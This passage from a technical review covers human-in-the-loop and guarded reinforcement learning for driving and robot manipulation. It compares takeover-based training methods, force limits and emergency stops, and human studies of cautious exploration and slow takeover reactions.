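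The near-zero figure excludes the guardian's own training by reinforcement learning, as with the guide in SaGui. When Peng and colleagues used worse guardians, which reached the destination in 60% or 30% of tests, the agent had more collisions during training.

They also prove a limit on the risk during training:

$$\hat V\le\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\left(1+\frac1\eta+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}K\right).$$

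V̂ is the expected number of failures, with later failures counting less. ε is the largest chance that the guardian takes an unsafe action at any step, and K measures the range of actions it allows. If ε is 0.0001, γ is 0.99, η is 0.05 and K is 1, the guardian's own risk is at most 0.01, but the limit for the agent is 1.2. The agent's limit is about 120 times higher because the agent may always choose the worst action the guardian allows. The experiments went much better than this worst case.

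### People at the steering wheel

Peng and colleagues also ran a small trial in which a person supervised the agent on a single map. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) then introduced HACO, a method designed for human supervisors. The person sits at a steering wheel, watches the simulated car and takes over by pressing a paddle.

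HACO uses no reward from the environment. When the person takes over, the critic learns to assign a higher value to the person's action a_h than to the agent's action a_n. It spreads these preferences to earlier states, so actions that lead to situations the person prefers also get higher values. When the person doesn't intervene, HACO encourages the agent to vary its actions, so the agent keeps exploring wherever the person permits it.

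The agent also pays a cost at the first step of each takeover:

$$C=1-\frac{a_n\cdot a_h}{\lVert a_n\rVert\,\lVert a_h\rVert} .$$

The cost is 0 if the agent's action and the person's point in the same direction, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. Varying the cost this way makes up for slow human reactions. The agent may already be correcting its mistake by the time the person takes over, and the cost is then low because it is doing what the person would have done. With a fixed cost of 1 instead, the agent learned to stay where it started. However, the cost does not depend on the strength of an action, so it is 0 if the agent brakes gently when the person would brake hard, with no steering in either case.

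The table compares the main results. The last row is a standard algorithm called SAC, which Li and colleagues trained with penalties for collisions.

| Method | Supervisor | Training steps | Steps driven by the person | Collisions during training | Success when driving alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGPO | Trained policy | About 200,000 | None | Close to zero per episode | 85% |
| EGPO, small trial | One person | 15,000 | A small part | About 6 | 90% |
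| HACO | One person per run | 30,000 | 8,316 | About 30 | 83% |
| SAC with penalties | None | 1,000,000 | None | About 2,768 | 82% |

EGPO's small trial was the easiest of the tests because it used only one map. In that trial, a standard method took 185,000 steps to reach a similar success rate, with a total collision cost of about 450.

HACO had about 92 times fewer collisions than SAC, mostly because it learned faster. It trained for 33 times fewer steps, and its collision rate per step was only about 2.8 times lower. Even with a person ready to take over the whole time, it had about 30 collisions in 50 minutes, or one every 100 seconds, which would be unacceptable in a real car.

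The person drove for 28% of the steps, or about 14 minutes, but had to watch for all 50 minutes. Takeovers became less frequent as the agent improved.

Li and colleagues also tested two older methods in which the agent learns to imitate the person's corrections. One had 38 collisions during training, but its agent reached the destination in only 4% of tests. The other had 77 collisions, and its agent reached the destination in 64% of tests. A low collision count during training can therefore result from good human driving, and is weak evidence that the agent has learned to drive.

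How people intervened also affected the result. When they took over less often and drove for longer each time, the agent succeeded about 40% of the time instead of 83%, though only one run used this style. People also tended to slow down when rescuing the car, and the agent learned to drive slowly and give way too often. In a different simulator, a HACO agent trained for 10 minutes matched a standard method trained for 500,000 steps, but both succeeded in only 35% of tests.

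*Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (2025) extends this approach to a wider range of tasks and control devices. The method, PVP, gives high values to the person's actions and low values to the agent's actions that the person overrode, then spreads those values to other states. It needs no reward from the environment and no training before the agent starts to act. In experiments with real people, PVP outperformed the methods it was compared with and gave participants a better experience.

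PVP assumes that the person always demonstrates the right action, and its results get worse when the person drives badly. It also assumes that the person is available and attentive throughout training. This matters for safety because HACO and PVP both learn from when a person intervenes, and neither can distinguish approval from inattention when the supervisor does nothing. PVP also cannot help with tasks that people cannot perform.

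## Human intervention during training on physical robots

If a supervisor reacts too late while a physical robot is training, the robot may be wrecked. In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) trained a full-sized car to follow a lane using a single camera, starting from random parameters, with a safety driver at the wheel. The reward was the distance the car covered before the driver took control, and each takeover ended the trial. The car learned to follow a 250-metre stretch of road in well under an hour of training.

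The agent could learn from a takeover that it had gone wrong, but not how to steer instead. The driver took over only when he or she judged the situation unsafe, so the number of takeovers was a rough count of near misses. In later systems, operators also take over to teach the task, so the number of takeovers is a much weaker measure of danger.

### How HIL-SERL trains a robot arm

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) introduced HIL-SERL in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. Most of the later work on robot arms starts from this system, which trains a robot as follows:

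1. The operator collects camera images of finished and unfinished attempts, and a classifier learns to tell them apart. The robot receives a reward of 1 when the classifier detects success and 0 otherwise.
2. The operator performs the task about 20 to 30 times with a hand controller. These runs go into a demonstration buffer.
3. The robot starts to practise. The operator watches and can take over at any moment, correct the robot for a few steps, and let go again.
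4. The program stores the robot's own transitions in an online buffer. It stores the operator's corrections in both buffers.
5. The critic and policy learn from batches drawn half from each buffer, as in RLPD, while the robot continues to practise.

Storing the corrections twice preserves their influence on training even when the robot's own attempts greatly outnumber them. The critic scores the operator's actions by whether they lead to success, so the policy does not have to copy them and the robot can learn a faster way to do the task.

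The tasks included inserting memory sticks and USB plugs, assembling a flat-pack shelf, and whipping a single block out of a Jenga tower. Luo and colleagues report near-perfect success, usually after 1 to 2.5 hours of training. Imitation learning succeeded about half as often, and its policies took about 1.8 times as long to do the tasks. The operator intervened often at first and hardly at all by the end.

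These results are strong evidence that a robot can learn precise skills on real hardware in an afternoon. They are weaker evidence about safety, because the main measures were success, speed and takeovers, and a robot could score well on all three after jamming many plugs against their sockets.

### What keeps the arm from breaking things

A robot trained this way usually has three kinds of protection: the operator, a compliant controller, and limits on where the arm may go. The controller comes from SERL, the software that HIL-SERL extends. The policy does not command the motors directly. It chooses a target position for the hand, and the controller pulls the hand towards that target like a damped spring:

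$$F=k\,e+d\,\dot e,\qquad \lVert e\rVert\le\Delta .$$

Here e is the gap between the target and the hand, k is the stiffness of the spring, and d controls the damping. The controller never lets the gap exceed Δ, so the spring force cannot exceed kΔ. For example, a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre and a maximum gap of 5 mm limit the spring force to 10 newtons, roughly the weight of one kilogram. Even a poor policy that keeps pushing a plug against the rim of a socket can press no harder than this, apart from the damping.

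The limits on movement can be just as strict. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists the ranges for each task. For inserting a plug, the gripper could move within a space 6 cm wide, 6 cm deep and 17 cm high, and tilt by about half a degree in each direction. This left little for it to hit except the socket at the bottom.

Both safeguards act faster than an operator can. In the same task, one action could move the gripper up to 1 cm. If the robot took ten actions per second and the operator needed half a second to react, the gripper could travel 5 cm before the operator intervened, almost the full width of its permitted space. The operator can anticipate a collision or stop one that has started, but the controller has to limit the force at the moment of contact.

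Liu, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-ResRL*, tested what happens without the operator. Like the residual method of Ankile and colleagues, theirs trains a small policy to correct a frozen one. The frozen policy has learned from 50 to 80 demonstrations, and the arm carries out

$$a=\begin{cases}\pi_{\text{base}}(s)+\lambda\,a_{\text{human}} & \text{if the operator intervenes}\\ \pi_{\text{base}}(s)+\lambda\,a_{\text{res}} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

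where a_res is the learned correction and λ, between 0 and 1, limits its size. The operator therefore nudges a policy that already half works, instead of steering the arm from scratch. The operator also marks successes and failures, and can end an attempt if the arm is in danger or hopelessly stuck.

The arm had an automatic emergency stop that triggered when a joint reached its limit or the external force became too high. In one hour of learning to insert a multi-pin plug, the stop triggered 15 times without an operator and twice with one. If the stops were independent and equally likely in both conditions, a split at least this uneven in the operator's favour would happen in about one in 850 experiments. The stops were probably not independent, though, since a policy may repeat a mistake until it learns to avoid it.

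The operator could also end a dangerous attempt before the automatic stop triggered, so the count of two excludes any attempts ended this way. Some of the improvement may have come from better learning rather than from rescues. Even so, this result is the most direct evidence among these studies that a person makes training on a real robot safer. The operator reduced how often the arm reached its limits, but the automatic stop was still necessary when it did.

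The experiment does not show how many of the 15 events would have damaged the arm without the stop. Finding out would require letting an inexperienced policy press the arm into the socket with no force limit, which could easily ruin the arm. A cheaper safeguard is to give the policy readings from a force sensor. The arm succeeded in 93% of insertions with these readings and 50% without them. Without the readings, it tended to stall or press too hard because the cameras did not show the inside of the socket.

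### Learning more from each takeover

An operator's correction can reinforce the mistake it fixes. Suppose the arm drifts off course, the operator brings it back, and the insertion succeeds 20 steps later. The critic then propagates the reward back through the whole attempt, including the drift. With a discount factor of 0.97, the drifting action gets 0.97^20 ≈ 0.54 times the credit of the final insertion. This can lead a policy to seek interventions, as when EGPO's simulated car learned to head for the edge of the road because its guardian would take over.

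Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, correct this error with a method called PACT. It works in four steps:

1. A small network learns from 20 demonstrations to estimate how much of the task is complete, from 0 to 1.
2. After a successful attempt that included a takeover, the program looks for a point before the takeover where the estimated progress fell. It marks the stretch from there until progress resumed or the operator stepped in.
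3. It compares the critic's values for the operator's action and for the action the policy would have taken at the takeover.
4. If the critic prefers the policy's action, the program lowers the critic's targets throughout the marked stretch.

The new target for a step in that stretch is

$$y_t=r_t+\gamma Q(s_{t+1},\pi(s_{t+1}))-\omega(t)\max\left(Q(s_h,a_\pi)-Q(s_h,a_{\text{human}}),\,0\right).$$

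Here s_h is the state when the operator takes over, and the weight ω(t) rises to 1 towards the end of the stretch, where the actions are more likely to have caused the problem. PACT also trains the policy directly to move towards the operator's action and away from the one the operator overruled.

On five tasks with a physical arm, PACT achieved an average success rate of 82.5%, compared with 58.0% for HIL-SERL. The operator controlled 32.3% of the steps, down from 47.1%. On the hardest task, an assembly, success rose from 10.0% to 62.5%, although the operator still controlled 47.2% of the steps.

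However, if the critic already ranks the operator's action slightly above the policy's, the subtracted term is zero and the drift keeps all its credit. PACT therefore corrects the ranking of two actions at the takeover but does not measure how dangerous the preceding actions were.

Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, also treat each takeover as a comparison between two actions. They add a learned gate β(s) that controls how much the comparison matters in each state. Alongside the ordinary reinforcement learning objective, the policy minimises

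$$\beta(s)\left(\lVert a-a_p\rVert-\lVert a-a_w\rVert\right),$$

where a is the policy's current action, a_p is the operator's action and a_w is the action the operator overruled. The program trains the gate towards

$$\beta_{\text{target}}(s)=\sigma\left(Q(s,a_p)-Q(s,a)\right),$$

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the critic values the operator's action at 0.8 and the policy's at 0.3, the target is 0.62. Once the policy's own action is worth 0.9, the target drops to 0.48, and the operator's old advice has less influence. In the robot's own data, where the operator did not intervene, training pushes the gate towards zero.

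The easiest of the three tasks was to press a bell from above without knocking it over from the side. A policy trained without the comparisons rushed towards the bell and often moved sideways when close to it. OHP-RL's gate was strongest where a sideways approach was most likely. This suggests that the policy learned something about why the operator had intervened, although the researchers did not count collisions.

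OHP-RL succeeded in 100% of tests with the bell, 70% when pushing a ball and 68% when moving a sandbag. HIL-SERL achieved 98%, 36% and 16% on the same tasks, and HACO achieved 0%, 6% and 4%. HACO's earlier success in learning to drive in simulation without any reward evidently does not carry over to tasks where the robot has to reach one particular result.

Mo and colleagues also tested a more cautious style of supervision with the sandbag, in which the operator only moved the robot away from danger and did not put it back on track. OHP-RL's success rate fell from 68% to 52%, while that of a rival method that partly imitates the operator fell from 66% to 30%. A supervisor who is worried about damage will probably intervene this way, so protecting the robot and teaching it the task can conflict.

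### Programs that do the operator's routine work

Many takeovers have little to do with danger. When Liu, Yu and colleagues examined why operators intervene in HIL-SERL, they found that the arm might hover around one spot, move away from its target because of a critic's error, or approach an obstacle. It could also get stuck against the object it was handling. Their system, AutoSERL, tries to deal with all of these problems using a single demonstration:

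- A section of the demonstrated path slides forward as the attempt proceeds. If the gripper is more than 2 cm from the nearest point in this section, and that point lies ahead, a motion planner moves the gripper back to within 5 mm.
- If the gripper makes almost no progress for 20 steps near the object, the planner moves it to a safe point. The program then replays the demonstration from there until the gripper is in contact with the object.
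- Once the robot completes the task with fewer than ten corrections in an attempt, all the assistance ends.

The distance test resembles the one in PI-SRL, with a motion planner in place of the teacher. The demonstrator kept clear of obstacles, so returning to the demonstrated path usually moves the robot away from them too.

AutoSERL succeeded in all 50 tests on each of the six tasks after 8 to 45 minutes of training. HIL-SERL also succeeded in every test but took longer to train on three tasks. For example, it needed 70 minutes instead of 35 to learn to hang up a spoon. AutoSERL also learned to insert a plug in 54 steps after a deliberately poor demonstration that took 99.

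Tests of individual components show that automatic help can reduce performance. Without the recovery procedure, guidance along the path worked worse than no guidance, because it could lead the gripper into positions where it got stuck. When the help never ended, performance in the drawer task peaked and then declined as the policy came to rely on it. Ending the help lets the policy explore on its own again, but it also removes the guidance that kept the arm near a known safe path.

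People still had to assign success labels for AutoSERL's training. Each of its six tasks involved one held object and one target. The method needed more help in harder tasks. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) found that people had to control 14.29% of AutoSERL's training steps across five other tasks. In one case, the gripper closed without catching a ring. AutoSERL moved the arm back to the demonstrated path but did not reopen the gripper, so the arm continued without the ring.

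Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, instead look for attempts that have stopped making progress. A network first learns from recorded attempts to give each camera image a value V between 0 for the start of a task and 1 for its completion. The system then calculates

$$R_t=(1-V_t)\sum_{i=0}^{7}0.9^{\,i}\left(0.005-\Delta V_{t-i}\right),$$

where ΔV is the change in value at one step. If the value stays at 0.4 for eight steps, R is about 0.017. If it has been rising by 0.01 per step when it reaches 0.4, R is about −0.017. A second network predicts R from the recent values and the expected result of the next action, and the system intervenes when the prediction is zero or higher. Using eight steps prevents it from reacting to every brief setback.

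The system then searches a memory of 120 to 240 past episodes for the situation most like the present one. Each entry includes a later state with a much higher value. A separate policy takes control for a short sequence of actions to move towards the later state in the matching entry. The transitions go into the replay buffer, so the main policy can learn from the recovery.

Average success across five tasks rose from 81% with HIL-SERL to 88%, but that is seven more successes in 100 tests, which could easily be chance. The share of steps under human control fell from 34.3% to 14.6%. This result is more convincing because the share fell in every task.

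Deng and colleagues conclude that operators spend most of their effort on slow, unproductive exploration rather than catastrophic failures. Their method reduces that effort, but steady progress is a poor sign of safety. An arm moving a porcelain cup quickly towards a shelf may still hit the cup against the edge. Deng and colleagues accept that people are still needed for rare or unsafe failures, and they did not count collisions or breakages.

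UniIntervene learns when to step in before training begins, so its rule can become outdated as the robot improves. UniIntervene++ keeps learning this during training. A scheduler repeatedly chooses which of three controllers should act next:

- the robot's current policy;
- a correction that steers towards a reachable point on a demonstrated path;
- a program called CodePolicy, which uses estimated object positions to plan movements and open or close the gripper.

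The scheduler learns the value of each choice from the task reward, minus penalties for using either kind of help and for taking a long time. A reliable helper could still keep the policy from practicing at all, so the system regularly makes the policy act alone for a while. It lengthens these periods after several good results and shortens them if the arm strays too far or an operator has to intervene for safety.

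In one task, moving a ring, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its success rate rose from 0% to 88%. Across five tasks, the average success rate was 89.67%, compared with 83.67% for HIL-SERL. Human control fell from 54.03% of steps to 0.77%.

However, the robot did not need much less help overall. People and programs together still controlled 56.04% of the training steps. In tests on two tasks, success fell to 0% without CodePolicy, so some of the operator's work has moved to the people who write and check that program. CodePolicy also depends on estimates of object positions, which can be wrong.

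The remaining takeovers matter most for safety because they occurred mainly early in training, when the policy could enter unsafe states. In the ring task, an operator controlled about 0.3% of the steps in a 131-minute run, or roughly 24 seconds. Someone still had to be ready throughout, and the labour formula of Saunders and colleagues implies that the watching time per dangerous event grows as such events become rarer. Lin and colleagues do not report how many collisions or breakages occurred, so it is unclear whether the operator prevented them all.

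### When a takeover is clumsy

An operator can guide a single arm smoothly with a hand controller, but taking over a humanoid robot is much harder because the operator has to control its body and both hands at once, usually without feeling what the robot touches. *ROVE* (2026), from researchers at XPENG Robotics and several universities, describes a takeover that begins by pausing the robot. A person in a motion-capture suit and headset then copies the robot's pose as closely as possible before taking control. Any remaining mismatch could make the joints jerk, so a filter smooths the first commands.

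The takeover itself can be a hazard. The robot can be paused while the operator gets into position only if it is safe at rest, as it usually is while wiping a whiteboard. Pausing does not help when the robot is losing its balance or has just let go of a glass.

The researchers divide each of these episodes into three stages: the robot's own attempt, a period in which the operator adapts to the robot's pose, and the recovery. During the middle stage, even skilled operators hesitate or pull the robot's hand back. The robot receives a reward of −1 for each ordinary step and −500 at the end of the middle stage. The large penalty marks the steps before it as leading to failure, while the recovery can still count as good behaviour.

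The critic then learns by minimising

$$\left|\tau-\mathbf 1\{\hat V<V\}\right|\left(\hat V-V\right)^2,$$

where V is its estimate and V̂ is the target calculated from the recording. With τ above 0.5, results that are better than expected count for more. Suppose half the attempts from some state return −50 and half return −500. The ordinary average is −275, but with τ at 0.9 the estimate is −95. The critic can therefore recognise that a state is recoverable even if the operator often handled it clumsily. It also learns from videos of people doing similar tasks, which contain no robot actions.

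Finally, the program labels the 30% of actions with the highest estimated advantages as good and the rest as bad. The robot's policy learns to produce both kinds, and the system steers it towards good actions when the policy runs. This lets the policy learn from the whole recording without treating every human action as worth copying.

Over three rounds of practice and correction, success rose from 45.0% to 80.0% at erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread in a toaster. A method that copied all the operator's corrections did worse than the policy trained only on demonstrations. With a longer planning horizon, success at erasing fell from 65% to 50% when the penalty came at the start of the takeover, because the operator's hesitation then counted as part of the recovery.

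This optimism is useful when failure means a missed mark on the board, but it would be risky near a catastrophe, because an estimate of −95 doesn't show that half of the attempts failed. *ROVE* reports results on success and the quality of the critic's estimates, which provide little evidence on whether takeovers prevented hard contacts or damage.

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, used a related method on a larger scale in $\pi^*_{0.6}$*: a VLA That Learns From Experience* (2025). A *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, is a large neural network that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The company's model learned from demonstrations, its own attempts and human corrections. A critic estimated whether each action improved the robot's prospects, and the model learned to act on a label that distinguished better actions from worse ones. The company treated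 the human corrections as good actions, an assumption that *ROVE* drops.

The company's robots folded laundry, assembled boxes and made espresso, in one case for 13 hours. On some of the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. A failed task may mean a badly folded shirt or a broken cup, so halving the failure rate does not show that accidents also halved.

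### Comparing takeover rates

Several of these studies include their own runs of HIL-SERL, so readers can see how stable its results are. The table gives average results, with HIL-SERL first and the newer method second.

| Newer method | Success in final tests | Training steps under human control | Dangerous events in the main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACT | 58% → 82.5% | 47.1% → 32.3% | Not counted |
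| OHP-RL | 50% → 79% | Lower, shown only as curves | Not counted |
| AutoSERL | 100% → 100% | No average given | Not counted |
| UniIntervene | 81% → 88% | 34.3% → 14.6% | Not counted |
| UniIntervene++ | 83.7% → 89.7% | 54.0% → 0.8% | Not counted |
| HiL-ResRL | Lower → over 90% | No average given | Emergency stops: 15 without a human, 2 with |

HIL-SERL's average success rate ranges from 50% to 100%, partly because the tasks and training times differ. Its takeover rate also varies between similar tasks. In the UniIntervene experiments, the operator controlled 30.5% of HIL-SERL's steps when wiping a whiteboard and 49.8% when folding a towel. In the later UniIntervene++ experiments, which came from the same university and used the same model of robot arm, these figures were 63.1% and 76.6%. A large reduction in takeover rate relative to HIL-SERL may therefore depend partly on how readily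 the operator stepped in during the comparison.

Training runs this short also can't establish a low accident rate. Showing that a robot has fewer than one accident per 100 hours would take about 300 accident-free hours. Emergency stops and excessive forces happen often enough to compare in a single hour, as Liu, Mai and colleagues did. A robot that stops automatically already has the sensors to record them.

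## How people explore and intervene in practice

Methods that have a person do the early exploration assume that people explore safely and that their actions teach the agent something useful. The first crash in Abbeel and Ng's autonomous helicopter project happened while a human pilot was testing the helicopter's limits. The pilot moved the control sticks through their extreme ranges, which strained the rotor head so much that it broke apart in mid-air.

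A single accident is weak evidence about pilots in general, but this pilot did face a conflict between flying safely and collecting useful data. Modeling the helicopter requires data on extreme commands, which gentle flying does not supply. Rahtz and colleagues' contractors faced a similar conflict, and some of them fell off the simulated arena while exploring it.

### When one bad choice ends the round

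In *Better safe than sorry*, Schulz, Huys and colleagues (2016) studied how people explore when they have to avoid bad results. In their first experiment, 61 online participants chose numbers between 0 and 10, in steps of 0.5, and received a score for each choice. Nearby numbers gave similar scores, with some random noise. Any score below a threshold ended the round, and about half of the numbers scored below it. Each round allowed up to ten choices and began with one number that participants knew to be safe.

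The researchers compared these choices with an algorithm for safe exploration. The algorithm estimates the score m(x) of every number x, along with its uncertainty σ(x), and treats a number as safe if

$$m(x)-3\sigma(x)\ge J_{\min},$$

where J_min is the threshold. Some safe numbers are *maximisers*, which might give the highest score. Others are *expanders*, whose results might show that further numbers are safe too. The algorithm values both kinds, so it pushes the boundary of the safe set outwards on purpose.

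The second experiment had 62 participants and used a grid of 441 positions. Each person played five ordinary rounds and five "safe" rounds, in which a score below 50 ended the round. The table shows how much each property multiplied the odds of a participant choosing an option, calculated from the published regression coefficients.

| Property of the option | Line of numbers | Grid, safe rounds |
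|---|---|---|
| Safe | 4.8 | 8.2 |
| Maximiser | 5.6 | 1.3 |
| Expander | 1.1 (not significant) | 1.0 (not significant) |

On the line, a two-step rule best described the choices, with participants first judging whether a number was safe and then looking for the best of the safe ones. On the grid, they seemed to consider only safety. They stayed close to the starting point in both experiments and mostly ignored options that could have widened the safe set.

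This caution did not reliably keep them safe. Rounds on the line lasted longer than they would have with random choices, but safe rounds on the grid did not. Participants did score better than chance on the grid. Judging danger was apparently much harder with two dimensions than with one, and a robot arm may have seven, one for each joint. However, the participants had no experience with the task and could earn a bonus of at most a dollar. A trained pilot knows the machine better than they knew the task and has more reason to be careful.

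Schulz, Wu and colleagues (2018) found in *Generalization and Search in Risky Environments* that people changed how they chose when the task became riskier, but generalised from one option to another in much the same way.

### A separate memory for danger

In *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025) investigated whether fear makes exploration safer. A standard reinforcement learning agent combines rewards and punishments into one number, so a large later reward can outweigh early injuries. Humans and other animals also have a separate system that learns to associate situations with harm and prompts them to withdraw.

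The researchers first built a simulated agent with both systems. One critic learns from rewards and punishments together, and a second learner predicts only punishment. When the agent chooses an action, the urge to withdraw has a weight of ω and the critic's values have a weight of 1 − ω. In the flexible version of the agent, ω depends on how surprising recent results have been:

$$\omega=\min(1,\kappa\,\Omega),\qquad \Omega\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,\Omega+\alpha\,|\delta|.$$

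Here δ is the latest prediction error, Ω is a running average of the size of these errors, and α controls how quickly the average changes. The constant κ was 6.5 in the main test, so an average error of 0.1 gives an ω of 0.65, and an average error of 0.02 gives 0.13. The agent is most cautious at the start, when its predictions are worst.

In a simulated grid with painful squares, the flexible agent incurred almost as little pain over 1,000 episodes as the safest agent with a fixed level of fear (ω), and it reached the goal in fewer steps. A moderate fixed ω reduced pain but slowed learning. At ω = 0.9, fear was so strong that the agent had trouble finding the goal, and it did badly on both pain and number of steps.

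These simulations show that a separate fear memory can make learning safer, but they measured total pain rather than catastrophes. The agent lost 0.1 points on each painful square, and no square could destroy it. Mahajan and colleagues also accept that a single system with greater sensitivity to punishment might behave similarly.

They then tested 28 people in virtual reality. On each of 240 trials, a jellyfish changed colour, and the participant had 2.5 seconds to touch it or pull back. A wrong choice could lead to a painful electric shock. In the first half of the experiment, two of the four colours carried a 50% chance of a shock whatever the participant did. In the second half, the right response to any colour avoided the shock 80% of the time.

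Participants received 89 shocks on average, compared with about 120 expected by chance. Direct tests of their choices and reaction times found no statistically significant evidence for the predicted effects of fear. Support for these effects comes from comparing models on a score that estimates how well each would predict data left out of the fit. A model with flexible fear scored better than one with fixed fear, but the largest improvement came from adding a constant preference for one action, which for most participants was touching the jellyfish.

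Uncertainty only ever decreased in this experiment, so fear's influence could have faded partly because people got used to the task. Mahajan and colleagues say a stricter test would also include colours that became less predictable. The human results are therefore much weaker evidence than the simulations for the claim that flexible fear guides exploration.

### What cautious people leave undiscovered

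A careful explorer may miss good options that lie beyond a dangerous region. In Schulz and colleagues' first experiment, the scores followed a randomly generated smooth curve. With their settings, such a curve crosses its middle level about three times on average, so the safe numbers usually formed separate stretches. A participant who stayed near the start would explore only one stretch. An agent trained on those choices would have no data on the others, even if one contained the best score.

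The participants may have been sensible to ignore expanders, because with only ten choices they had little time to benefit from a larger safe set. The same habit is a bigger problem when someone is demonstrating for a robot, which may use the resulting data for years.

One of Mahajan and colleagues' simulations shows how fear can have this effect. The agent could reach a small reward of 0.1 safely, or a reward of 1 by crossing a painful patch that carried a penalty of at least 0.5. Without the fear system, it chose the two routes about equally often. As the level of constant fear increased, it took the painful route less often and learned less about the larger reward. Avoiding the patch is right if it could kill the agent, but if it only hurts, avoiding it is a mistake that loses the agent the larger reward.

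People can also keep avoiding something that has stopped being dangerous. In *Costly avoidance of Pavlovian fear stimuli and the temporal dynamics*, participants gave up rewards to avoid a signal they had learned to fear. Their avoidance weakened over time but was still strong at the end, even though the feared outcome had not occurred in 324 trials. Similarly, an operator who has seen a robot arm hit a shelf might keep the arm away from that shelf long after an engineer has fixed the fault.

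How much this matters depends on the learner. A pessimistic agent will stay inside the demonstrator's limits, while an optimistic one may cross them without warning. More varied demonstrations, like those of Smart and Kaelbling's sloppy driver, would help, but they are practical only where mistakes do little harm, such as causing a detour down a corridor.

### When people correct a robot

Supervisors respond to the agent's mistakes, which demonstrators have not seen when they choose what to show. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) studied when supervisors step in and how good their corrections are. Eight people experienced in controlling robots remotely each supervised a simulated arm as it trained on three manipulation tasks with the HIL-SERL method. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 transitions, of which about 40,000 were under human control.

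To judge the behaviour, the researchers trained a reference policy for each task, with a critic that estimated the value of any state, V\*(s), and of any action in that state, Q\*(s,a). They then compared the moments just before takeovers with other moments.

The robot's latest action was about as good in both cases, so a single bad action did not explain why people stepped in. The difference lay in recent progress,

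$$V^*(s_t)-V^*(s_{t-k}),$$

which is the change in value over the last k steps. Takeovers tended to follow a plateau or a fall. This fits Deng and colleagues' finding that operators spend most of their effort on slow, unproductive exploration.

The instructions may explain part of this result, since they told participants to intervene when they judged the robot unsuccessful or too slow. Stalled progress also leaves many takeovers unexplained. On held-out human data, a model based on progress predicted 61% of takeovers, but only 17.5% of the takeovers it predicted happened. A model based on the quality of the latest action did worse, predicting 45% of takeovers, with only 11% of its predictions correct.

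The corrections themselves were often poor:

- The person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. A coin toss between the two would choose the better action half the time.
- After a corrective action, the robot was on average about three times as far from finishing, in steps, as after the best available action. The figure for actions in ordinary demonstrations was about twice as far.
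- In 30.1% of the stretches under human control, the robot ended up further from the goal.

Part of the gap may arise because people and the reference policy do the task differently. If a person grasps an object from the left when the policy would grasp it from the right, the critic could underrate a good plan. The participants also had to use a hand controller and two camera views. Even so, these results are a serious problem for methods that treat every correction as right.

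The study's results are much weaker evidence about safety, because stalled progress is not the same as danger. The reference critic measured only how soon the arm would finish, so it would penalise a person for taking a slow detour around something fragile. The study therefore does not show how well people foresee catastrophes.

### Treating a correction as a suggestion

Teegavarapu and colleagues designed their algorithm, Q-OIL, to learn from human corrections without assuming they are always right. The agent receives a small bonus b for each step under human control, which encourages it to try similar actions. But an ordinary critic would also assign some of this bonus to the mistakes that led the human to take over.

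Suppose a takeover lasts 20 steps, the bonus is 0.025 and the discount factor is 0.99. With a single critic, the robot's last action before the takeover would gain about 0.45 in value, compared with a reward of 1 for completing the task. The robot could then learn to seek takeovers, as EGPO's simulated car did.

Q-OIL prevents this by training two critics. The task critic ignores the bonus and learns towards the target

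$$y_{\text{task}}=r+\gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a'),$$

while the optimistic critic learns towards

$$y_{\text{opt}}=r+b\,\mathbf 1_{\text{human}}+\gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a').$$

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy would take there, and the indicator is 1 when a human is in control. Both targets use the task critic to estimate future value, so a bonus at a later step cannot propagate to an earlier one. In the example, the action before the takeover gains nothing, and each corrected step gains only 0.025.

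The policy learns to choose actions that the optimistic critic values highly and, to a lesser extent, to copy the corrections. As takeovers become rarer, they make up a smaller share of the replay buffer and the bonus has less influence. In simulation, success was stable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5. With a single critic, performance fell as the bonus grew.

Four people supervised six learning methods on two simulated tasks, for a total of 48 runs. Q-OIL succeeded most often and needed the fewest interventions. HIL-SERL did not learn the tasks within the 8,000- and 12,000-step limits.

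On a physical arm, one person supervised training on three tasks: putting a pen in a bowl, unbuttoning a shirt and inserting a peg. Teegavarapu and colleagues report success rates 10 to 50% higher than those of the other methods, with almost 30% less human effort. They also used Q-OIL to improve a pretrained vision-language-action model on two tasks that needed two arms:

| Task | Success: reinforcement learning with imitation | Success: Q-OIL | Steps under human control |
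|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle in a bag's side pocket | 0% of 30 tests | 50% of 30 tests | 25.2% → 18.1% |
| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube | 30% of 10 tests | 70% of 10 tests | 23.8% → 10.7% |

The bottle result is convincing for those trained policies, but chance could easily explain the difference in the coffee task. In simulations, most of the methods did well with a perfect supervisor, and Q-OIL's lead was largest when the corrections were worst.

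The main results do not include a count of collisions. Treating corrections as suggestions makes sense when a person guides a clumsy grasp. Giving equally little weight to a command meant to keep the agent from driving off a ledge would be dangerous, because a mediocre teacher of the task may still be right about the ledge.

### Reacting in time

A supervisor who recognises danger may still act too late. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles about drivers who have to take over from an automated car. The average time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate use of the wheel or brake was 2.72 seconds across 520 cases from published studies, and 1.14 seconds across 1,143 cases from four manufacturers.

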